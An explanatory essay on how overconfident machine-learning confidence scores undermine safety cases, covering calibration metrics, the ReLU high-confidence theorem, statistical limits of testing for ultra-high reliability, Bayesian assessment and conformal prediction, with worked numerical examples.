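# Overconfident machine-learning outputs and the certification of safety-critical systems

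## How an overconfident output weakens a safety argument

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Carmakers use such models to find pedestrians in camera images, hospitals use them to read scans, and aviation engineers are developing them for tasks such as recognising a runway. Many models attach a confidence score to each output, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the output is to be correct. Other parts of the system act on this score, so a car may slow down when it drops, and a hospital may pass low-scoring scans to a doctor. Engineers call it abstention when the model declines to give an output and hands the case to a person or a fallback. A model is overconfident when its scores exceed the share of its outputs that are correct. This is a safety problem because the system treats a wrong output with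 a high score like a correct one, without triggering the protection that a low score would.

Systems whose failure can kill people usually need formal approval. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product meets the requirements set for it. In the broad sense, certification also includes approvals that regulators grant under other names, such as clearance for a medical device or type approval for a car.

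In many industries the applicant supports the request with a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, based on a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe in a given application and environment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the two. A claim like "the vehicle is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers split it into narrower claims until each can be checked directly against evidence.

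A safety argument for a driverless shuttle with a camera might make the narrow claim that the shuttle seldom acts on a wrong reading of the road. The support might be that the detector gives low confidence scores to most of its errors, and that the shuttle slows down whenever the score is low. If the detector in fact gives its errors high scores, the claim fails, even though the shuttle still slows down at low scores as promised. Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false, and an undercutting defeater takes away its support. Evidence of overconfidence usually starts out as an undercutting defeater, because it leaves the shuttle's safety unproven without proving that the shuttle is dangerous.

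### Why the approval of ordinary software does not carry over

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety cases were developed for systems with precise specifications and predictable parts. The aviation software standard DO-178C shows this traditional method at its strictest. According to Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), when a software failure could cause a catastrophic accident, the standard requires engineers to trace every system requirement through two levels of software requirements to source code and test cases. They must also trace every piece of code back to a requirement, and code without one counts against the applicant even if it works.

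A neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, has no such code to trace. Its behaviour comes from its weights, often millions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match the examples. No engineer can point to the weights that implement "detect a pedestrian at dusk". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describes a further problem with testing. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests run, and treat a branch that never runs as a warning. In a neural network every neuron plays some part in every computation, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage and the measure loses its value.

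The industry committee drafting a machine-learning standard for aviation describes the same gap in its slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). According to the slides, engineers can trace source code to requirements but cannot trace a low-level design that a machine developed. The draft standard excludes software at the two highest levels of criticality.

Zietsman attributes the difficulty partly to randomness, pointing to models that sample their outputs. That explanation fits language models better than it fits a fixed image classifier. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, note that such a network returns the same result each time it receives the same input. But two nearly identical images, in which a pedestrian has moved slightly, can produce different results, and nobody can predict which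 images the network will get wrong. They therefore compare network errors to random hardware faults. Engineers cannot remove such faults one at a time, so they estimate how often the faults occur and add a mechanism to catch them.

Testing alone cannot complete the safety argument, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, avoided this problem for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. A table already lists the right advisory for these systems at every point on a grid of flight situations, but full-scale tables of this kind are too large for onboard memory. The researchers trained a network to reproduce the table, compared the two at every grid point, and stored the disagreements in a small lookup table that overrides the network. Their best networks got at least 97% of the entries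 right, and the lookup table corrects the rest. The combined system needs no confidence score, because its developers have already found every error on the grid.

No such table exists for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can list every street scene with its correct answer. The safety argument therefore has to rely on samples, and for any single output in operation, it often relies on the model's own confidence score.

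### Where the score comes from

A classifier, meaning a model that picks one of several fixed classes, first computes a raw number for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1:

score of a class = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

With logits of 4 for "car", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "bicycle", softmax gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Most systems use the largest value as the confidence score. If all three logits double, the answer is still "car", but its score rises to 0.997. The score therefore depends on the scale of the logits as well as their order, and the formula does not relate that scale to how often the model is right.

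Training tends to push scores up. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that the training labels put the whole probability on the correct class, so the network comes closer to its target by producing scores closer to 1. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that the usual training objective does penalise confident errors on the training data, but this does not guarantee realistic scores. They also note that the scores must sum to one. A system that reads handwritten postal codes has ten possible answers, and if a squashed insect covers the digit, the system must still divide its score among those ten. Developers cannot easily add a "none of the above" class, because they lack data for everything that might belong in it. For one common type of network, mathematicians have proved that high scores can occur far from anything in the training data.

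Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty behind a score. Aleatory uncertainty comes from the data, as when a sensor is noisy or a figure is too distant in an image to tell whether it is a person or a post. More training data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned, and it shrinks as the training data grow. Fog can cause both, because it hides detail in the image and may be rare in the training set. Another sensor would help with the first problem, and more foggy training images would help with the second. A single score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so an engineer cannot tell from it which remedy would help.

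The data a model receives in use can also differ from the data used to develop it, which is called distribution shift. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that was trained on the streets of San Francisco and then encounters snow in Boston. An input unlike those in the development data is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and the model's test results don't guarantee its performance on such inputs.

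Certifiers try to limit the problem by approving a system only for an operational design domain (ODD), a stated set of conditions such as certain roads, speeds and weather. An ODD does not exclude every out-of-distribution input. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) mention stop signs printed on shirts or held upside down by a traffic officer in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. A car can encounter such signs on an ordinary street in fine weather, well inside its ODD, and its training images may not include any examples of them.

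### Calibration, and a first example

A model is calibrated when its scores match how often its outputs are correct. For example, about 90% of the outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct. Calibration is a property of groups of outputs, because a single output is either right or wrong and cannot show that 0.9 was the proper score for it.

To measure calibration, testers sort outputs into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its outputs that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the groups. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a paper on classifiers that fail when their inputs drift, gives the standard formula, which in plain notation is:

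ECE = sum over groups of (outputs in the group / all outputs) × |accuracy of the group − average score of the group|

The vertical bars discard the sign, so the ECE alone does not reveal whether scores are too high or too low.

Suppose a system falls back to a safe behaviour only when its confidence score is below 0.9. Out of 1,000 images, it accepts the outputs for 800, with an average score of 0.99, so the engineers write in the safety case that about 1% of the accepted outputs, or 8, will be wrong. But only 90% are right, so 80 are wrong, ten times as many as the safety case assumed. The system still falls back whenever the score is below 0.9, as designed, so a log of fallback events would show nothing unusual.

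The ECE would reveal the problem in this case, because a gap of 0.09 on four fifths of the outputs adds at least 0.07 to the ECE. The engineers could also have avoided the mistake by counting errors in a labelled test instead of averaging scores. Counting errors is harder in operation, because usually nobody supplies the right answers and the score is the only estimate available.

### The confident-error rate

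The safety case needed the confident-error rate, which is the share of all inputs on which the model is wrong but its score is high enough for the system to act on the output. In the example, it is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. Tambon et al. and Bloomfield et al. call this the "remaining error rate". *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) defines a "generalized risk" that equals this rate when every output is either right or wrong.

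Two similar measures have the same 80 errors in the numerator but different denominators. If 100 of the 200 outputs the system rejected were also wrong, there were 180 errors in all.

| Measure | Confident errors divided by | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Confident-error rate | all inputs | 80 / 1,000 = 8% |
| Selective risk | accepted outputs | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| Silent failure rate | all errors | 80 / 180 = 44% |

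Traub and colleagues explain that selective risk suits a patient who wants to know how far to trust a result that the system has already accepted. The silent failure rate, which *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* reports for a score threshold of 0.8, can mislead a certifier who sees it alone. A model that makes 10 confident errors and no others in 10,000 inputs has a silent failure rate of 100%. A much worse model that makes 1,000 errors, 200 of them confident, has a rate of only 20%, although it lets through twenty times as many confident errors.

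A low confident-error rate is not enough by itself, because a system that rejects every output has a rate of zero and is useless. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore pair the rate with the share of inputs on which the model is both right and confident. They cite experiments on images of German traffic signs in which some methods kept that share above 80% with a confident-error rate below 0.1%, and they judge that this would still need significant improvement. At ten images a second, a rate of 0.1% means 36 confident errors an hour, so a respectable test result can be far from a safety target expressed per hour. This is not a count of dangerous events, because successive images resemble one another and a system that tracks objects over time may filter out some isolated errors.

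### Good calibration on average, bad calibration in fog

The second example has no overall overconfidence at all. A detector gives every frame the same score, 0.971. Clear weather accounts for 95% of the traffic, and there the detector is right on 99% of frames. Fog accounts for the other 5%, and there it is right on 61%. Overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.61 = 0.971

which equals the score. All outputs fall into one group, the gap in that group is zero, and the ECE is therefore zero. Yet in fog the detector is overconfident by 36 points.

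In 10,000 frames the detector makes 290 errors, and 195 of them fall in the 500 foggy frames. With a threshold of 0.9, none of the 290 errors triggers a fallback. The confident-error rate is therefore 2.9% over all frames and 39% in fog. Because fog is not spread evenly over the year, a vehicle may drive through it for an hour at a time, and the relevant rate for that hour is 39%.

The ECE of zero also depends on the weather. If the operator moves the same vehicle to a coast where 30% of the traffic is in fog, accuracy falls to 87.6% and the ECE rises to about 0.095, even though the network hasn't changed. This is a simple case of distribution shift. An ECE describes a model's performance on a particular dataset, so a certifier needs to know which dataset was used.

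A real detector would probably give foggy frames somewhat lower scores, but the extreme case shows that calibration is different from the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A constant score can be perfectly calibrated without having that ability. Scores can also separate right outputs from wrong ones when they are poorly calibrated. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss one method in which the network learns its confidence as an extra output and another that combines several networks. The learned scores were generally lower, but both methods separated correct from incorrect outputs about equally well, given a threshold of 0.7 for the learned scores and 0.9 for the combined networks. They conclude that a safety requirement has to specify the error rate instead of the threshold, and that developers must find a suitable threshold again each time they train the model.

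Aravantinos and Schlicht think that safety engineers can largely ignore calibration. In their view, a fault is either present or absent, and the score is only a tool for detecting it. They would measure the share of faults the threshold catches, which is called "diagnostic coverage" in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. In the first example the threshold catches 100 of 180 errors, or 56%. The argument is persuasive for a fixed threshold tested in the right conditions, but weaker when the score is also used elsewhere. A planning program may combine the camera's score with a radar reading, a doctor may read 0.97 off a screen, or an engineer may copy an average score into a safety case. All three uses treat the score as a probability, which leads to errors when it is not one.

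Even a perfectly calibrated score covers only part of what safety requires. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of safeguards for autonomous machines, gives the example of a robot that confidently chooses a path from a map that shows free space where there is none. The score may fairly estimate how good the path is on that map, but it does not account for an error in the map. Errors also differ in consequence. A detector that is right 99% of the time might misplace litter bins or miss children in the other 1%, and the score does not distinguish between these errors. Aravantinos and Schlicht therefore insist that safety is a property of the whole vehicle, not of the network alone.

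### Four kinds of failure

The remedy for a confident wrong output depends on how it came to affect the world. Most cases involve at least one of four failures.

A model is overconfident overall when its scores are too high across its outputs, for example when they average 0.99 on outputs that are right 90% of the time. Developers can detect this with a labelled test set and can often reduce it by rescaling the logits.

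Local overconfidence means that a model's confidence scores are right on average but too high in some conditions, such as in fog, at one hospital or for one type of object. Only a test that reports each condition separately will reveal it, so somebody has to think of the condition beforehand. Confident errors on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are a form of local overconfidence, and they are the hardest to find because the test data contain nothing like them.

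Sometimes the fault lies in how the system uses the confidence score. The planning software may ignore a low score, or the component may produce no usable score. The runtime monitor, a separate component that watches inputs or outputs during use and triggers a warning or a fallback, may also miss the dangerous case or react too late. Better calibration would not help if the rest of the system ignores the score.

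The last failure is over-trust, in which a person relies on the output more than its accuracy warrants. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who cannot tell when to override a model may defer to it too much. This can happen even when the scores are well calibrated, or when the display shows no score and the operator gets used to the machine being right.

One accident can involve several of these problems. If a detector misidentifies a pedestrian in fog with a confidence score of 0.97 while the supervising driver is looking at a phone, local overconfidence and over-trust both contribute. Investigators need the recorded scores to tell overconfidence from a failure to use the score, because the same crash can happen whether the planning software acted on a high score or ignored a low one.

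## Why networks can be certain about inputs they have never seen

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost every input to such a network, the confidence score approaches 1 as all the input's values are multiplied by a growing number. This multiplication moves the input ever further from the training data, so the network becomes almost certain in a region where its developers had no data.

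### The theorem and its proof

At any given input, each ReLU either passes its number on or returns zero. As long as none of them switches, the logit of each class is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights, so the network is piecewise affine. Convolutions, residual connections and the usual pooling layers preserve this property.

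The theorem requires that the logits be piecewise affine, that inputs can grow without limit, and that no region give two classes identical weights. Hein and colleagues consider the last condition very weak because normal training would hardly ever produce identical weights. Under these conditions, for almost any input x and any small margin ε, there is a scale factor t at which some class scores at least 1 − ε on the input tx. The exceptions are exact ties, which have zero probability for a randomly drawn input.

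The proof takes four steps:

1. Follow the ray that starts at the origin, where all input values are zero, and runs through x. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one for good.
2. In that last region, each logit equals t × slope + constant. The slope is the sum of the values of x, each multiplied by the weight that the class gives it.
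3. No two classes have the same weights, so, apart from ties, one class has the steepest slope. Its lead over every other class grows without limit as t increases.
4. The softmax score of the leading class is 1 / (1 + sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes). As the leads grow, the exponentials shrink to zero and the score tends to 1.

A very small network shows the effect. It has two inputs and two ReLUs, h1 = max(0, first input) and h2 = max(0, second input), and two classes:

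logit of "car" = 0.3 × h1 + 0.1 × h2 + 0.1

logit of "pedestrian" = 0.1 × h1 + 0.1 × h2

| Scale factor | Input | "Car" logit | "Pedestrian" logit | Lead | Score for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| 10 | (10, 20) | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.891 |
| 100 | (100, 200) | 50.1 | 30.0 | 20.1 | 0.999999998 |

The predicted probability of a car for the original input is close to 50%. The scaled inputs keep the two numbers in the same proportion and provide no further evidence of a car.

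Adjusting the finished scores does not solve the problem. Developers often use temperature scaling, which softens scores by dividing all logits by a constant. If the constant is 10, the score at scale 100 falls to 0.88, but at scale 1,000 it rises to 0.999999998. Rejecting inputs that score below a threshold also fails, because the score passes any threshold below 1 at a large enough scale.

Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, behave differently. Each logit is a sum of contributions from stored points, and each contribution shrinks as the input moves away from its point. Far from all the stored points, every logit approaches zero, so the classes receive nearly equal scores.

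### Newer architectures

Many current networks, including most language models, contain layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a fixed average and spread for each input. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that this bounds the logits, so the score cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, gives no such protection, because it bounds the logits only for the training data.

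Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for infinitely wide networks that predict a quantity and are trained to convergence on squared error. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded across all inputs. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. The researchers also trained finite networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in the larger proteins, against 31% for the network without it, although all had explained about 60% on small proteins.

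A finite output can still be far too confident. In the car example, a lead of 20.1 was enough for a score of 0.999999998. The bound that Ziomek and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so it allows enormous outputs for a large dataset. The bound also depends on the training procedure, because no single bound covers all the weights that fit the training data equally well.

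### The objection that images are bounded

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a camera never produces an image multiplied by 100. Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem does not directly apply to images, and tested how much this matters. They scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the median scale factor was 8.1. They then brought the pixels back into the valid range, and the network's confidence still exceeded 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images.

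In another test, they searched for the highest score they could get by changing each pixel of a noise image by at most 0.3. The average score reached 1.000 on all four datasets. Without the search, noise images averaged 0.825 on the CIFAR-10 network. Many valid images with extreme scores therefore exist, but the researchers had to construct them in these experiments.

Natural changes often have the opposite effect. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise and sketches in place of photographs. The more the new data differed from the training data, the closer the average prediction came to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this guess is the share of each class in the training labels. They found that unfamiliar inputs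 tend to produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants determine the output.

This does not contradict the theorem. Scaling an input strengthens the signal, while the changes Kang and colleagues studied mostly weaken it, and their mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size. They also found exceptions, such as inputs that an attacker has designed to mislead the model. The best blind guess can also have a high score. If 97% of the training labels are "clear road", a network that falls back on that guess will report a clear road with a score of 0.97.

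Because of the theorem, an applicant cannot argue from good test results alone that a ReLU network's confidence score will drop whenever an input is unfamiliar. But a certifier cannot derive a failure rate from the theorem, because it does not cover how often a camera will record a scene within the ODD that the network misclassifies with high confidence. The theorem applies more directly to inputs without a natural limit, such as a pressure or a laboratory value, where a unit error can make a value a thousand times too large. A simple range check in front of the network would stop such an input.

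### Why training inflates scores near the data

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one training example is −log(score of the correct class). In the previous section's example, the logits for "car", "pedestrian" and "bicycle" were 4, 1 and 0. Doubling them cuts the loss from 0.066 to 0.003 if the object is a car, but raises it from 3.1 to 6.0 if the object is a pedestrian. Over many such examples, doubling therefore lowers the average loss as long as fewer than about 2% are pedestrians and the rest are cars.

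A large network can often classify every training example correctly. Scaling up its logits then always reduces the training loss, because there are no errors left to penalize. The network still misclassifies some new images, and the larger logits raise its confidence scores for those errors too.

In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) observed this growth while training a network on CIFAR-10. The logits grew both for CIFAR-10 images and for pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data. In one comparison, a familiar and an unfamiliar image both received a confidence score of 1.0. When the researchers changed the loss so that the size of the logits no longer mattered, the scores were 0.66 and 0.14.

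A network's accuracy can improve while its confidence scores get worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that a 110-layer network's test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its cross-entropy on the test images rose, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept the version with the worse probabilities.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves this effect for a simpler model: logistic regression, essentially a one-layer classifier, with noisy labels and at least as many adjustable weights as training examples. If training continues indefinitely, the weights grow without limit and the calibration error never falls to zero. Stopping at the right moment makes the error approach zero as the dataset grows, but that moment depends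 on the true model, which a developer does not know. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. *Socrates Loss* (2026) reports that under cross-entropy the weights grow sharply at about the point where miscalibration begins.

*No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out that larger scores worsen calibration only if accuracy fails to keep up. Language models train on the same loss, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) finds that the part of the loss that reflects confidence makes up a growing share of it as models get larger. Once the correct next word fragment has the right rank, raising its probability does not improve the ranking. This suggests that the incentive to raise scores persists in large models, although the share of a loss does not measure calibration.

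### Networks that provably lose confidence far away

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, changed the way the network computes its score. Besides the classifier, they train two density models, which estimate how common an input is among familiar data (F) and among a broad collection of other images (U). With M classes, the score in their experiments is:

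score of a class = (softmax score × F + U / M) / (F + U)

Suppose there are ten classes and the softmax score is 0.99. The final score is 0.545 when F and U are equal, and 0.109, close to an even split, when U is a hundred times F. Meinke and Hein build the density models so that F decreases faster than U, and they derive an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class can score much above 1/M, where M is the number of classes. They also certified whole regions around images of random noise, in which no image can score above 11% on a ten-class task. In every such region they searched, they found an image to which an ordinary network gave a high score.

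Rashid and colleagues use a simpler construction. They add a class for unfamiliar inputs, and its logit depends on the squares of the network's last internal values, which eventually outgrow the other logits. In the car example, the extra logit could be 0.01 × h1² + 0.01 × h2² − 3. At scale 100 it reaches 497, far above the 50.1 for "car", and the car score drops to practically zero. At scale 10 the extra logit is only 2, and "car" still scores 0.86. The proof covers only the limit and doesn't guarantee anything about the distances in between.

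The experiments show the same division. The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measured what share of unfamiliar inputs it let through. On noise scaled up by a factor of 10,000, the ordinary networks let through at least 99% and the new method none. On more realistic test images, the new method trained on CIFAR-100 still let through 26%, compared with 77% for the ordinary network. Most of that improvement probably comes from the 300,000 additional images used to train the extra class, because a network with an extra class but without the squares, trained on the same images, let through 27.5%.

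Meinke and Hein's method has a similar limit. They measured how often a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. With their method, a network trained on CIFAR-100 and shown CIFAR-10 photographs reached 80.2%, barely above the 78.6% of an ordinary network. The two datasets contain similar small photographs of different things, so a guarantee based on distance does little to separate them.

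A high score does not even guarantee that a classifier's output is stable near the input. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can be as confident as desired at one point while its output changes arbitrarily fast nearby. With two classes, for example, the first class's lead might be 10 at the point and fall by 10,000 for every unit of distance. The first class then scores 0.99995 at the point, but a step of 0.002 gives the same score to the other class. The proof constructs such a classifier but does not show that normal training produces one.

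For a road vehicle, the important unfamiliar inputs are often close to the training data. A picture with the upside-down stop sign mentioned earlier differs from an ordinary street scene in only a small patch of pixels. It is probably too close to the training data for either guarantee to apply, so developers can learn what score the network gives it only by testing the network on such pictures.

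## What statistical guarantees can and cannot prove

How many test pictures a developer needs depends on how rare the errors have to be. Suppose a model processes n inputs without an error, and each input is an independent draw from the conditions of use. If the true error rate is p, such a clean run has probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result, a statistician sets this probability to 5%:

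(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

If a model makes no errors in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. A model with a higher error rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the error rate p. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

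To show with 95% confidence that a model's confident-error rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 test inputs without a single confident error. One error raises the requirement to about 47,000 inputs, and two raise it to about 63,000. A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing with 30,000 inputs. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

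The bound requires independent images, and much of what a camera records is not independent. At ten images a second, 30,000 images amount to 50 minutes of driving, perhaps on one road in one kind of weather. Even a well-spread sample gives a weaker bound for rare conditions than for all conditions combined. If 5% of the 30,000 images show fog, the bound for fog rests on 1,500 images and is only 1 in 500.

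Someone also has to establish what the right answer was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a runtime monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If it allows the manoeuvre, later recordings usually show whether that was safe. If it brakes, the braking changes what happens next, so a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking.

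In their illustration, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two missed hazards. With two events, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3, so the upper bound on missed hazards is 1.3 in 10,000. If the log records only that four decisions were wrong, a cautious assessor might count all four as missed hazards, which raises the bound to 1.8 in 10,000. In a more elaborate Bayesian analysis, however, Salako and Muhammad found that coarse data like this can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use it conservatively.

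### Rates that no test can reach

Aviation engineers commonly require that a catastrophic failure have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion test hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), made this argument for conventional software. They worked at NASA and took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. They then calculated how long testers would have to wait for the first failure:

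| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Engineers had hoped to get around this by extrapolating. As programmers fix bugs, the failure rate falls, and a statistical model can project the trend. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend held.

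Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about 3 times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence the figure could be as high as 1 in 100, and no feasible test can settle whether the failures are independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Joint failures did appear in experiments on less reliable programs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would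 allow. The same doubt applies to two neural networks trained on the same images, since fog that causes one to fail may well affect the other.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. But flight-control systems and typical camera networks handle ten or more inputs a second.

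Computers have become much faster since then, so testers can now simulate enormous numbers of hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit their 1993 paper, which had reached similar conclusions. They accept that simulation has helped, but point out that it shifts the doubt to the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. For a camera network, an assessor must also ask whether simulated fog looks like real fog.

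The lowest failure probability that engineers can prove depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it. A protection system of a few lines of code allows much stronger claims than an air traffic control network. Later writers often credited the two with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand, but the two reject this reading.

### Evidence from outside the test

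The rule of three does not use anything an assessor knew before the test. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updating those probabilities with the results. The difficulty is that the starting probabilities largely determine the conclusion when the test produces few or no failures.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. Their assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable result. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a required limit p is then at least:

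θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Take a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate for human drivers, and a design goal a hundred times lower. The rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. The formula gives:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
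| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | 0 |

At 90%, prior evidence cuts the driving by three quarters. The last row shows the price, because an assessor who starts out 95% sure needs no road test at all. The argument is then only as good as the reasons for the starting figure. (The two kinds of 95% also differ in meaning. The rule of three concerns how often an unsafe car would pass, and the Bayesian figure is the probability that this car is safe.)

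After a single death, the method of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles, whereas the classical calculation requires 435 million. The larger figure assumes a prior confidence of 90% and a minimum failure probability of about 10^-15 per mile, which they suggest because tyres and engines fail too. After a death, the worst case becomes a prior under which a car that meets the goal is practically perfect. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so under this prior the death is strong evidence that the tested car does not meet the goal.

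Confidence of 90% in a neural network is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues look for that confidence mainly in the parts around the network, such as a simple subsystem without machine learning that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend a related idea, the "probability of perfection". Suppose a camera network misses 1 in 10,000 obstacles, and a simple radar brake works in parallel. If engineers are 99% sure that the brake contains no fault at all, the chance that both fail on the same obstacle is at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. Multiplying is valid because a perfect brake never fails, whatever the camera does. An assessor still has to check that the reasons to doubt one part are not also reasons to doubt the other, and that "no fault" also rules out obstacles the radar cannot see. The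 99% needs evidence too, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" later turns out to be false.

Even a small doubt of this kind can swamp an impressive number. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of 1 in 10 million per flight, and that the other 10% are much worse, at 1 in 100. The risk of boarding a new model is then

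0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. A modest second argument helps more than further refinement of the first. If engineers can show that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 even when the main claim is wrong, the total drops to about 1 in 100,000. Safe operation then lowers the bound further, by mathematics that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out.

### Conformal prediction

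The methods so far estimate how often a finished system fails. Conformal prediction changes the output instead. It replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen average rate. For a classifier and a target miss rate of 10%, a developer proceeds as follows:

1. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training. They form the calibration set, and in this example n = 100.
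2. For each image, compute 1 minus the confidence score of the correct class. This "nonconformity score" is large when the network gave the correct class a low score.
3. Sort the 100 values and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Since 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, this is the 91st smallest value, q.
4. For a new image, output every class whose confidence score is at least 1 − q.

The image in the earlier example scored 0.936 for "car", 0.047 for "pedestrian" and 0.017 for "bicycle". If q is 0.90, only classes that score at least 0.10 enter the set, so the output is "car". When an overconfident network is wrong, it often gives the correct class a tiny score, which raises q. If q is 0.96, the minimum score falls to 0.04 and the output becomes "car or pedestrian". The system can act on a set with one class and slow down for any other set.

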